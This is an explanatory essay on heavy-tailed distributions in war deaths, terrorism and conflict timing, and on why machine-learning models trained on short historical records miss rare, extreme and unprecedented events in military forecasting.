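# Heavy tails in war and strategy, and why machine learning misses rare events

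## What heavy tails are and what a trained model learns from

Some quantities that matter in war have heavy tails, which means that a few enormous cases can outweigh all the others combined. The standard example is the number of people a war kills. Armed forces now use machine learning, software fitted to past cases, to help plan operations, and intelligence services hope to use it to spot coming crises. But the past contains hardly any of the enormous cases. Whether a model fitted to that past can help with the events that matter most depends partly on statistics and partly on how training works.

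### Light and heavy tails

A distribution gives the values a quantity can take and how probable each is. Its tail is the far end, where the values are large and the probabilities small. Human height has a short tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review by the physicist Newman, puts most adults at around 180 centimetres. The tallest man on record stood 272 centimetres and the shortest 57, a ratio of 4.8.

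War deaths are very different. The Correlates of War project, whose data most researchers use for wars between states, lists 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), the median war caused 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War caused 16,634,907, about 2,100 times as many. A man 2,100 times as tall as the typical man would be nearly four kilometres tall. The 38 interstate wars since 1946 in the same data caused 93,334 battle deaths on average, or about 3.5 million in total, which is less than a quarter of the number in the Second World War.

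Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans with heavy-tailed heights and the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million of them would stand 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone averaging heights while walking down a line of these people would find the sample adequate for most of the walk, because they would pass long runs of tiny people and only very occasionally meet someone tall enough to change the average.

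A light tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve, which falls by the same factor for every fixed step up in value. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) defines X as light-tailed if the average of exp(tX) is finite for some t above zero, and heavy-tailed otherwise. Because exp(tX) grows so quickly, its average is finite only if the probabilities of large values fall quickly too. The normal distribution (the bell curve, which heights roughly follow) is light-tailed, and a draw from it lands more than three standard deviations above the mean only about once in 700 tries. The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, is heavy-tailed even though its mean and variance are finite, and power laws can have much heavier tails.

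### The tail exponent

In a power law, the probability of exceeding a size x falls as a power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−a)

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 1, the probability of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of ten when that size grows tenfold, whether from a thousand deaths to ten thousand or from a million to ten million. If a is 0.5, the same tenfold increase cuts the probability only by a factor of about three. Real data rarely follow a power law over their whole range, so researchers usually fit one only above some minimum size.

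The mean is finite only when a is above 1. If we divide the sizes into bands whose upper limit is twice their lower limit, such as 1,000 to 2,000 and 2,000 to 4,000, the sizes double from one band to the next while the probability shrinks by a factor of 2^a. Each band therefore adds 2^(1−a) times as much to the mean as the band below it. When a is above 1, these contributions shrink by a constant factor and their sum is finite. When a is 1, every band adds the same amount, and when a is below 1, each band adds more than the last, so in both cases the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared sizes, which quadruple from band to band, so it is infinite whenever a is 2 or less.

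Every sample has a finite average, and no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, make the second point about their own estimate from 565 conflicts, which taken literally would give war deaths an infinite mean. In practice, as Newman explains, an infinite mean implies that the average of a sample never becomes a reliable guide to the next sample. The average is fairly small most of the time and occasionally huge, depending on whether the sample includes a giant case. The total is also heavily concentrated in the largest cases. Even when a is 1.1 and the mean exists, the largest fifth of cases hold about 86 per cent of the total. When a is below 1, given enough cases, the top 1 per cent hold nearly all of it.

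Researchers report this exponent in different ways. Many give the exponent of the density, the curve showing the relative probability of each exact size. That exponent is a + 1, because the density is the slope of P(X > x) with the sign reversed, and taking the slope of a power changes its exponent by one. An appendix to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) calls the density's exponent the "scaling exponent" and a the "Pareto exponent". Cirillo and Taleb instead report a shape parameter, ξ, which equals 1/a.

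| Number reported | Relation to a | Mean infinite if | Variance infinite if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent, a | a | a ≤ 1 | a ≤ 2 |
| Density exponent, α | a + 1 | α ≤ 2 | α ≤ 3 |
| Shape parameter, ξ | 1/a | ξ ≥ 1 | ξ ≥ 1/2 |

These parameters are easy to confuse, and confusing them changes the conclusion. Clauset's figure of 1.53 for large interstate wars is a density exponent, so a is 0.53 and the fitted curve has an infinite mean. A reader who mistook 1.53 for a would conclude that war deaths have a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb's ξ of about 1.5 is close to Clauset's figure but corresponds to an a of about 0.67.

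### How a model learns from past cases

Most of the forecasting models at issue come from supervised learning. A developer collects past cases, each with some inputs and a known outcome. For a conflict model the inputs might be a country's population, its income and its recent violence, and the outcome might be the number of battle deaths in the following month. The developer then picks a type of function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, and an algorithm tunes the parameters until the function's outputs come close to the known outcomes. Closeness needs a measure. That measure is the loss function, ℓ, and training makes its average over all the cases as small as possible:

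L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i and y_i are the inputs and outcome of case i, n is the number of cases, and f_θ is the function with parameters θ. Every case has the same weight, 1/n, so a month in which a world war breaks out is weighted the same as a peaceful month, although a bad miss on the first may still produce a larger loss, depending on ℓ. When one outcome is far more common than another, a situation called class imbalance, most of the terms in the average come from the common outcome.

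Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain the consequences to military readers with a toy example. They take eleven points from a parabola, add small measurement errors and fit a curve. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together, but it drifts away in the wide gap between the eighth and ninth points, where no data constrain it. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly there. The model still produces an output for the gap, with no sign that it is a guess. Methods for estimating the uncertainty of each prediction exist, but Stadelmann and colleagues note that they often need a lot of computation and expertise, and that commercial systems often lack them.

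They also write that "what is not in the data will not be in the model". This is a sound warning, but taken literally it is a bit too strong because, as their own account shows, the developer's choice of function adds knowledge from outside the data. If the developer assumes in advance that war sizes follow a power law, the model will give probabilities to wars larger than any on record, though those probabilities may not be reliable.

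Developers evaluate a model by measuring its loss on a test set, which is a group of cases held back from training. The result is a fair estimate of later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. With a heavy tail, the test can mislead even when this condition holds. For example, the record contains only one war as large as the Second World War. If that war is in the training set, the test set contains nothing of its size. If it is in the test set, the model trained without it, and under many loss functions the score depends mostly on that single case. A deployed model usually doesn't learn what it missed, because developers generally fix its parameters before deployment.

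### Rare, extreme and unprecedented events

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter here because a model fails on each for its own reason.

A rare event has a low frequency, whatever its size. An extreme event is very large in some measured variable. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book textbook, pairs shark attacks with wildfires in a review question. Shark attacks are rare, but none kills ten thousand people. Wildfires are common, and the sizes of those on US federal land span six orders of magnitude in the data Newman plots. That wide spread does not prove a power law, and Newman thinks a pure one is the wrong curve for these fires. When an event is rare, a model has a few examples and a very large number of non-examples, so getting the few wrong barely changes the average loss. When events are extreme, a handful of cases make up most of the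 total, so any estimate depends on which of them the record happens to include.

An unprecedented event is one whose kind or size does not appear in the training data. Giving rare cases more weight does not help, because the data contains no examples of such an event. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when COVID-19 changed people's habits. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in.

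An event can be rare, extreme and unprecedented at once, but it stops being unprecedented once a model's training data include it. The Second World War, with about 73 million dead, is the largest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's two thousand years of data. It would have been all three for a model trained in 1938. It is still rare and extreme for a model trained today, and only a larger war would be unprecedented in size.

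### The worry in military AI

The case against relying on learned models in war makes two claims: that strategic variables have heavy tails, and that learned models miss those tails. Strategic variables are measurable quantities that shape or record the conduct of a conflict, such as deaths, duration or the stakes an opponent sees. Each claim needs its own evidence. If war sizes had light tails, a model that missed the largest wars would not miss much, and if some training method reliably captured the extremes, heavy tails would be little more than a statistical difficulty.

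*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda, argues that developers have reasons to make their systems partly robust but little reason to prepare them for long-tail events outside prior experience. It also notes that people cope badly with such events, such as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. A model's failure on a long-tail event therefore does not by itself show that a human analyst would have done better.

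Military use has since grown quickly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a US Army corps in which 20 people, using a system called Maven, did targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. In the war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to help plan its operations, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Armies repeat targeting thousands of times, so neither case has much to do with the tail. The problem arises in forecasting, and governments and companies promote AI for that as well. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) lists applications on offer or under discussion, including predicting crises, forecasting uprisings and estimating whether a plan of action will succeed.

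In an April 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco and colleagues warn commanders that data on combat and war are scarce. There are huge numbers of social media posts and news stories, but "hundreds at most" of the outcomes to be predicted, such as uprisings. Adversaries also hide their most valuable capabilities, which are often their rarest. The available data are skewed because some friendly units have poor communications, one busy sensor can dominate the data on an area, and a capable enemy plants false information. The report compares this with weather, which people have measured for a long time with good instruments, and which obeys physical laws they understand reasonably well. Forecasters can still predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Where data are as scarce as they are for war, Probasco and colleagues judge AI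 less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case.

A second report from the same month reached a similar conclusion but was more hopeful about a solution. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with officials, academics and companies, it concluded that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably, because individual leaders' decisions are hard to model and the data are inadequate. Geopolitical events are relatively rare, and records of them don't consistently include what put a country at risk or what triggered the violence. Hardly anyone has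 gathered data on what keeps a country stable. Most datasets hold dozens or hundreds of samples, while the academics interviewed wanted tens of thousands. The report proposes a large American and British programme to collect and standardise the missing data.

Models have improved a great deal since April 2025, but the number of past wars to learn from has not grown with them, and it is doubtful that collecting more data can help much with the largest wars. Clauset finds that a new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, ten thousand of them would take about nineteen thousand years. A dataset could reach tens of thousands of cases only by including protests, coups and minor clashes. Those cases would probably help a model forecast events of the same kinds, but they would help with great wars only if great wars resemble them.

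The sources seem to differ on whether rare, extreme events are extensions of ordinary ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues, relying on one academic they interviewed, hold that a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which forecasters know a lot about, whereas a rare geopolitical event is not an extension of ordinary politics in the same way. A power law seems to suggest the opposite, since a single curve covers both moderately large wars and gigantic ones. Both views could be right, because the curve describes how often wars of each size occur, and wars with entirely different causes can fit the same curve. A statistician could then put a rough probability on another war the size of the Second World War within a century, while an analyst would still have no idea where to look for it.

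## Which variables in war have heavy tails

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, collected data on what he called "deadly quarrels" from 1820 to 1945, ranging from homicides to world wars. He concluded that the sizes of wars follow a power law, now called Richardson's law, and that new wars begin at random at a constant rate. The law implies that there is no statistical break between catastrophic wars and ordinary ones, as *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out. A constant rate would mean that any apparent trend toward war or peace is due to chance.

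### Deaths in whole wars

Richardson's methods were crude by modern standards. Clauset retested both claims, first in a 2018 paper and then in a book chapter, using the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data, which count only battle deaths. Clauset told Nautilus in 2018 that battle deaths are the more consistent measure over two centuries because different kinds of war kill civilians and soldiers in different proportions.

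The fitting method comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. Suppose that the power law holds above some minimum size, x_min, and that n wars are at least that large. The best estimate of the tail exponent is then

a = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

The researcher estimates the power law's tail exponent as one divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of each war's size to the minimum size. The researcher repeats the calculation for different minimum sizes and keeps the one that brings the fitted curve closest to the data. To check the fit, the researcher generates many artificial datasets from the fitted curve. If a tenth or fewer of them fit the curve as badly as the real wars do, the researcher rejects the power law.

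For interstate wars the best minimum is 7,061 deaths, and 51 of the 95 wars are at least that large. This fit gives the a of 0.53 mentioned earlier, plus or minus 0.07. About 78 per cent of the artificial datasets fitted worse than the real one, so the power law passes the test easily. The error is small compared with the gap between 0.53 and 1, above which the mean would be finite. If the power law is the right curve, sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain the infinite mean.

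Other collections of wars give similar numbers. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports density exponents of 1.54, 1.63 and 1.64 for three conflict databases, two of which begin only after 1945. These databases mix civil wars with wars between states, which matters because the two kinds of war grow in different ways.

### The time between wars

Unlike the sizes of wars, the gaps between them appear to have a light tail. Clauset finds that the number of years from the start of one interstate war to the start of the next, anywhere in the world, fits a geometric distribution, in which the probability falls by a constant proportion (here about a third) with each extra year. The longest gap in the data is 18 years, about nine times the average, whereas the largest war was about 2,100 times the size of the median one. The fit for gaps passes by a smaller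 margin than the fit for sizes, with a score of 0.13 against the usual cut-off of 0.1.

The result changes if we follow one pair of states at a time. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (2023), Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues measured how long each pair went from the end of one dispute to the start of its next. They found that the 2,369 gaps between 1816 and 2014 followed a power law with a density exponent of about 1.3 in the range from 250 to 20,000 days (about 55 years). Rivals often clash again within a year or two, but some pairs go decades without a dispute.

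Both findings can be true. Even if each pair of states has its own bursts and lulls, the combined sequence for all pairs can look like wars starting at random. The two studies also count different events, because Okamoto and colleagues include disputes in which a state only threatened or displayed force. Their evidence for individual pairs is weaker. They tested seven pairs, including India and Pakistan, with 20 to 39 gaps each. A power law was plausible for all seven, but they could firmly reject a light-tailed exponential curve for only three: China and the United States, Iran and Iraq, and Russia and the United States.

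The time until the next war anywhere in the world probably doesn't have a heavy tail, but the time until the next clash between two particular rivals probably does, at least up to a few decades.

### The long peace

Since the Second World War there have been fewer large interstate wars, and no war has come close to its scale. Many scholars credit this "long peace" to nuclear deterrence, democracy, trade and alliances. If the process that generates wars changed in 1945, most of the large wars in the record predate the change, and a model fitted to them may misjudge the current risk.

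Clauset counts a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of the data. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the historical starting dates and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. Of these simulated histories, 62 per cent contained a period at least as long and peaceful as the long peace, and about 11 per cent contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

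He then extended the simulation into the future. If large wars keep occurring at the slower post-war rate, the pattern will take about 100 years from 2003 to become statistically distinguishable from luck. In the interview with Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. There has already been one since then, as Russia's war in Ukraine has killed far more than 26,625 soldiers.

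This is weaker evidence for an unchanged world than it may sound. Statisticians at the University of Oslo describe the result as a null hypothesis that Clauset has not yet rejected, and, as he acknowledges, a test with so few large wars can easily miss a real change. The probability also depends on which years we consider. The 62 per cent counts a peaceful period anywhere in the 181 years. If we look only at 1940 to 2003 and assume that large wars kept arriving at random at the earlier rate, we would expect about ten, and five or fewer would occur only about 6 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for a decline, because people picked 1940 as the starting point after seeing what followed. Still, the data seem compatible both with no change and with large wars becoming half as frequent.

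Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known optimist, argues that a person's chance of dying in a war has fallen. Clauset told Nautilus that this is compatible with a stable rate of wars of each size, because the world's population has grown so much. He objects to using war deaths per capita to look for trends, because rapid population growth almost always makes that figure fall.

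The effect of nuclear weapons is harder to judge. In Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, Clauset says that they have evidently changed neither how often interstate wars start nor how large those wars become. But the data include no all-out nuclear war, so they can't show the most important possible effect, which is that nuclear weapons might make a war between great powers less likely but far deadlier if one happened.

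### Terrorist attacks and battles

Terrorist attacks also have a heavy tail, but a less extreme one. Clauset and Woodard studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013). Above ten deaths, the density exponent is 2.4 ± 0.1, so a is about 1.4. With this exponent, the mean number of deaths per attack is finite but the variance is infinite, so a sample average can take a very long time to approach the true mean.

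The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist attack. Clauset and Woodard tested whether they were an outlier. They removed those attacks from the data, drew new samples from the rest, fitted a tail to each sample, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would be that large. Their estimates range from 11 to 35 per cent, so the data on smaller attacks were enough to show that an attack of that size was unlikely but plausible.

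This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about extremes from ordinary cases, but it depends on treating the sizes of attacks as independent draws from one unchanging worldwide process. A reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objects that attacks come in clusters, with one making others more likely soon afterwards. It also doubts that we can learn much about rare human acts from history alone. A forecaster working from past data in 1864 would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were.

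Researchers have also measured deaths in the individual clashes, bombings and massacres that make up a war. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* finds density exponents scattered around 2.5 in Colombia, depending on which armed groups were fighting. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, report values mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 for events from 2023 to 2025. They explain these values with a theory that groups of fighters repeatedly merge and then scatter when they sense danger. If each group kills in proportion to its size, the theory predicts an exponent near 2.5, with lower values where large groups hold together well.

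Abdou and Johnson also noticed that the exponent seemed to drop before the largest battles, and they think such a drop might one day serve as an early warning. They call this tentative because the casualty reports are poor and often rounded. They fitted only power laws and did not check whether another distribution would fit as well.

| What researchers measured | Density exponent | a | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
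| Deaths per interstate war, 1823–2003 | 1.53 | 0.53 | Clauset |
| Deaths per terrorist attack, 1968–2007 | 2.4 | 1.4 | Clauset and Woodard |
| Deaths per event in Yemen and Syria, 2023–2025 | mostly 2.5–3.5 | mostly 1.5–2.5 | Abdou and Johnson |
| Days between disputes of the same two states, 1816–2014 | about 1.3 | about 0.3 | Okamoto and colleagues |

Deaths per war have a much heavier tail than deaths per event within a war. Adding up a fixed number of events doesn't change the exponent, so the heavier tail must come from differences between wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) simulates wars whose events follow power laws, with an exponent that varies around 2.5 from war to war. The exponent for total deaths per simulated war falls within the range observed in real wars, about 1.5 to 1.7. A model trained on thousands of individual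 clashes could therefore predict the size of a typical clash correctly and still badly underestimate how large a whole war can become.

### How escalation makes wars large

A war can become large because the fighting starts out intense, lasts a long time, or escalates. Clauset and colleagues tried to separate these causes using yearly estimates of battle deaths in each conflict from 1946 to 2008.

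Across all the wars in the study, duration accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale. By 2008, the Ethiopian government had been fighting the Oromo Liberation Front for 25 years, with about 650 deaths in total, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in the four years from 1946.

To measure escalation, Clauset and colleagues divided a war's deaths in each year by its deaths the year before, so a ratio of 2 means that the fighting became twice as deadly. The most common ratio is exactly 1, probably because the people who compiled the data sometimes had only a total for several years and split it evenly. In any given year, a war has roughly a 10 per cent chance of becoming about twice as deadly and a 1 per cent chance of becoming ten or more times as deadly. Overall, sharp falls are about as common as sharp rises.

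Because these ratios multiply, a war that starts at a moderate level can end with a huge death toll. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and the next three ratios are 5, 4 and 1, the yearly deaths are 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 20,000, or 46,000 in total. Without escalation, the same war would have killed 4,000 over the four years. A fall in the second year would have prevented most of the deaths, because each year's deaths are a multiple of the previous year's.

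Clauset and colleagues then simulated civil wars by drawing a first-year death toll, a duration and a series of ratios from the historical data. The simulated totals closely matched the real ones. When they removed escalation and multiplied the first-year toll by the duration, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

Once a civil war kills more than about 500 people a year, it tends to become less deadly the next year, and this tendency grows stronger as the death toll rises. In *War Size Distribution*, González-Val (2014) similarly found that the more deaths a conflict had between 1989 and 2010, the more slowly its deaths grew. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a civil war may run short of people, recruits or money because it takes place inside one country. States can tax and conscript on a much larger scale, and their allies can join in, as happened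 in 1914. Clauset and colleagues find no comparable tendency in interstate wars, which appear about as likely to escalate further as to wind down, however large they have become.

The evidence for interstate wars is much thinner than for civil wars. The yearly data include only 22 interstate wars, and only 18 lasted long enough to provide ratios, so a modest brake on escalation could easily go unnoticed. To simulate interstate wars, Clauset and colleagues had to use ratios from civil wars and make the first year 20 times as deadly. This produced slightly too few of the largest wars. They got a close match by applying two ratios per year, reasoning that wars between states escalate faster. Because the simulation needed these adjustments, it shows that escalation could have produced the historical pattern but is weaker evidence that it did.

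The model's forecasts are very broad. For a hypothetical civil war starting in 2025 in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most of the simulated death tolls fall between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Even a forecaster who had the correct model of escalation and knew that such a war was about to start would be unsure of its size by a factor of a thousand. Better knowledge of the particular war might narrow the range, but Clauset and colleagues leave open why some conflicts escalate and others do not.

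### The dispute over the far tail

The distribution of war sizes clearly has a heavy tail, but it is much less clear that the tail follows a power law. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, which can look almost the same as a power law over the sizes on record but falls faster beyond them. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman compared the two on 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. The lognormal fitted very slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. A stretched exponential, whose tail also falls faster than a power law's, fitted about equally well. The ordinary exponential, which is light-tailed, fitted badly enough to be ruled out.

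They got the same ambiguous result for terrorist attacks. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, did reject the lognormal for attacks, and *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* rejects it for events in Afghanistan, Colombia and Iraq. For whole wars, González-Val also finds that the lognormal fits poorly, especially among the largest. But his case for the power law relies on the wars falling close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warn that lognormal data can look straight too. There have been fewer than a hundred interstate wars, which is probably too few to tell which distribution they follow.

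The choice of curve makes little difference for wars of sizes that have already happened, but it can make an enormous difference for larger ones. Theory so far gives reasons to expect either a lognormal or a power law. Multiplying random ratios for a fixed number of years tends to produce a lognormal, while González-Val notes that random growth with a lower limit on size produces a power law. In the escalation study, the number of years is also random, so the totals need not follow a lognormal.

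A power law for war deaths can't continue forever, because the number of people is limited. Clauset's fitted curve implies that about one interstate war in 3,000 would cause at least eight billion battle deaths, which is nearly everyone alive. The true curve must bend down before that point, and it may do so much earlier if governments run out of soldiers, money or public support. Cirillo and Taleb build the population limit into their estimate, which makes the mean finite. This limit sets where the curve must end, but the data don't show where it starts to bend.

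Clauset tested his model with an extreme case, a war with a billion battle deaths. If nothing changes, the median wait for such a war is 1,339 years. He told Nautilus that nobody should treat this as a prediction. If the same rules had applied throughout history, such a war would probably have happened already, so the rules must have changed at some point before 1823. One reason is that the world's population was below a billion until about 1800.

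Another objection is that a curve fitted to all wars takes its slope mostly from the small ones, which are far more numerous. If the real tail gets steeper as wars get larger, extending that slope overstates the chance of an extreme war. The data show some sign of this. González-Val fits all 95 interstate wars and gets an a of 0.464, a heavier tail than the 0.53 that Clauset gets from the largest 51. Clauset also notes that the distribution of smaller wars curves slightly more than a power law should.

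The difference between these two fits is fairly modest, though. If González-Val's curve starts at the data's minimum of 1,000 deaths, about one war in 600 would reach a billion deaths, compared with about one in 1,000 on Clauset's curve. The margin of error on Clauset's exponent matters more, since moving it by 0.07 in either direction gives anything from about one in 440 to one in 2,300. Fitting only the largest wars removes one source of exaggeration, but it leaves fewer cases to estimate from and doesn't help if the curve bends beyond the largest war on record. A generalised Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case, can at least allow for such a bend.

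### Opponents' behaviour

All the evidence on sizes concerns outcomes. A death toll is the result of many decisions by at least two sides, along with terrain, weapons, medicine and luck. A heavy tail in deaths therefore doesn't imply a heavy tail in what an opponent decides to do. An opponent might choose among a few fairly similar moves, and the war could still become enormous because each side keeps responding to the other.

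Most of the measurements that seem closest to behaviour are also based on death counts. Clauset and colleagues measure escalation as the ratio between deaths in consecutive years. A tenfold rise could follow from a deliberate decision to widen the war, or from an offensive that both sides expected to be short. Abdou and Johnson discuss the sizes of groups of fighters but infer them from the number of people killed. If an airstrike by a single crew kills fifty people, their method treats it like an attack by a large group.

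The best evidence of heavy tails in behaviour itself is on timing. Okamoto and colleagues measure the gaps between disputes, which depend on when governments chose to threaten, display or use force, and find a heavy tail within the limits of their data. None of these studies measures how many troops an opponent commits, how large each step of an escalation is, or how much damage a cyberattack does. Each of those might have a heavy tail, but showing it would require data on that variable rather than casualty figures.

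## How a short and biased record hides the largest events

Deaths are the best recorded of all these variables, but even for deaths the record is too short to show reliably how large a war can become. Part of the problem is simple arithmetic. Suppose that every new war has the same probability, d, of exceeding some size, and that wars are independent of one another. The first war stays below that size with probability 1 − d, the first two both do with probability (1 − d)², and the probability that n wars include none that large is

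(1 − d)^n

Clauset measured a tail exponent close to 0.5 for wars. With an exponent of 0.5 and a minimum of 1,000 deaths, the probability that a war exceeds ten million deaths, 10,000 times the minimum, is 10,000^(−0.5), or one in 100. The Correlates of War data contain 95 wars, and a record of that length includes none above ten million deaths with probability 0.99^95, or about 0.38. In more than a third of possible histories, then, even a complete list of wars would give a model no training example of that size. The probability that a war exceeds a billion deaths is one in 1,000, and the chance that a record of 95 wars includes none that large is 91 per cent.

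The real record does contain the Second World War, which is roughly what we would expect from the example's curve, since half of all 95-war records would include a war with more than 19 million deaths. Whatever the distribution, the next war has a one in 96 chance of being larger than all of the previous 95, because each of the 96 is equally likely to be the largest. If it is the largest, then under the example's curve it has an even chance of being at least four times as large as the previous largest.

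It is also hard to learn much from the absence of very large wars in a record. If none of 95 wars exceeded some size, the true probability of a war exceeding it could still be as high as 3.1 per cent, because at that probability 95 wars in a row would stay within that size 5 per cent of the time. A record would need 298 wars, or about 570 years at the historical rate, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one war above 10 million deaths. If large wars come in clusters, a record without any is even more likely than these calculations suggest.

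### Why the recorded average is usually too low

With an exponent of 0.5 the mean is infinite, so we cut the distribution off at eight billion deaths, roughly the world's population. This cutoff barely changes the other probabilities. The true mean is then about 2.8 million deaths per war, and wars with more than 10 million deaths account for more than 96 per cent of it. If a record happens to contain none of those wars, its expected average is only 100,000 deaths per war.

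About 85 per cent of possible 95-war records have an average below the true mean, and half have an average below roughly 300,000 deaths, about a ninth of the true mean. The other 15 per cent have averages that are too high, sometimes by a huge amount, because a single war with a billion deaths adds more than 10 million to the average of 95 wars. The errors cancel out over all possible records, so the sample mean is technically unbiased. But we have only one record, and its average is much more likely to be too low than too high.

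An average stabilizes slowly with more data when the tail is heavy. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) measures how heavy a tail is by how fast the average error shrinks as the sample grows. For a light-tailed quantity, four times as much data halves the typical error. For deaths in terrorist attacks, with a tail exponent of about 1.4, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. In the running example, doubling the number of wars roughly doubles the typical average, until the upper limit starts to matter.

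### Recovering the missing part of the mean

Cirillo and Taleb tried to estimate how far the recorded average death toll falls below the true average. They first converted each war's death toll to the same share of the world's 2015 population. The Second World War's 73 million deaths become about 228 million. The Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China, which by their figures killed 19 per cent of humanity, become about 1.35 billion.

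They set the upper limit on deaths, H, at 7.2 billion, the world's population in 2015. The standard tools for very heavy tails assume that there is no limit. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity, using the formula

φ(y) = L − H · ln((H − y) / (H − L))

Here y is a war's death toll and L is the smallest toll considered. The formula hardly changes tolls far below the limit, so 228 million becomes 231 million. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion. For a war that killed 99 per cent, it would rise to 33 billion, and for one that killed everyone, it would become infinite.

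They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched values above 145,000. A theorem from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, shows that for a large class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow this distribution, so they don't need to model the smaller wars. The fitted shape parameter, ξ, is 1.59, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.63 and an infinite mean.

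Finally, they reverse the stretching. Every size on the fitted curve maps back to a size below 7.2 billion, so the mean becomes finite. They call the result the "shadow mean" because it is not visible in the data. The shadow mean for conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths is 36.9 million, 2.08 times the sample mean of 17.7 million. The ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88 with other thresholds. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) propose the same method for other quantities with a remote limit, such as a firm's losses, which cannot exceed its capital.

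The direction of this correction is more certain than its size. Putting the published parameters into their formula gives about 30 million, not 36.9 million, and moving ξ by one standard error either way gives a range from about 22 million to 42 million. All of these exceed the sample mean. But with the published parameters, about 60 per cent of the recovered mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any in the past two thousand years. The method assumes the fitted curve holds for such wars, and there are no data to check that assumption.

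Rescaling by population is also open to question. Clauset compares it to assuming that doubling Canada's population would proportionally increase the violence of a war in Yemen. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on rescaling, because Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis with unscaled deaths and still found a recovered mean at least 1.6 times the sample mean.

To test whether missing conflicts affect the result, researchers deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times. The tail parameter ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of these trials. This is good evidence that random gaps in the historical record don't create the heavy tail, but it can't rule out systematic errors.

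### Kinds of event that have never happened

A fitted curve can give some probability to events larger than any on record, but not to new kinds of event. If an analyst sorts past wars by how they began and uses each kind's share of the record as its probability, the probabilities add up to one, which leaves none for a kind that has never occurred. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the probability of unseen kinds the "missing probability mass" and treats estimating it as a basic problem of machine learning.

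The usual solution dates from the Second World War, when I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

A war that is the only one of its kind in the record would have been new to anyone who knew only the other wars. The share of such wars in the record therefore estimates the chance that the next war will be of a new kind. If 12 of the 95 wars were each the only one of their kind, the estimate would be 12/95, or about 13 per cent.

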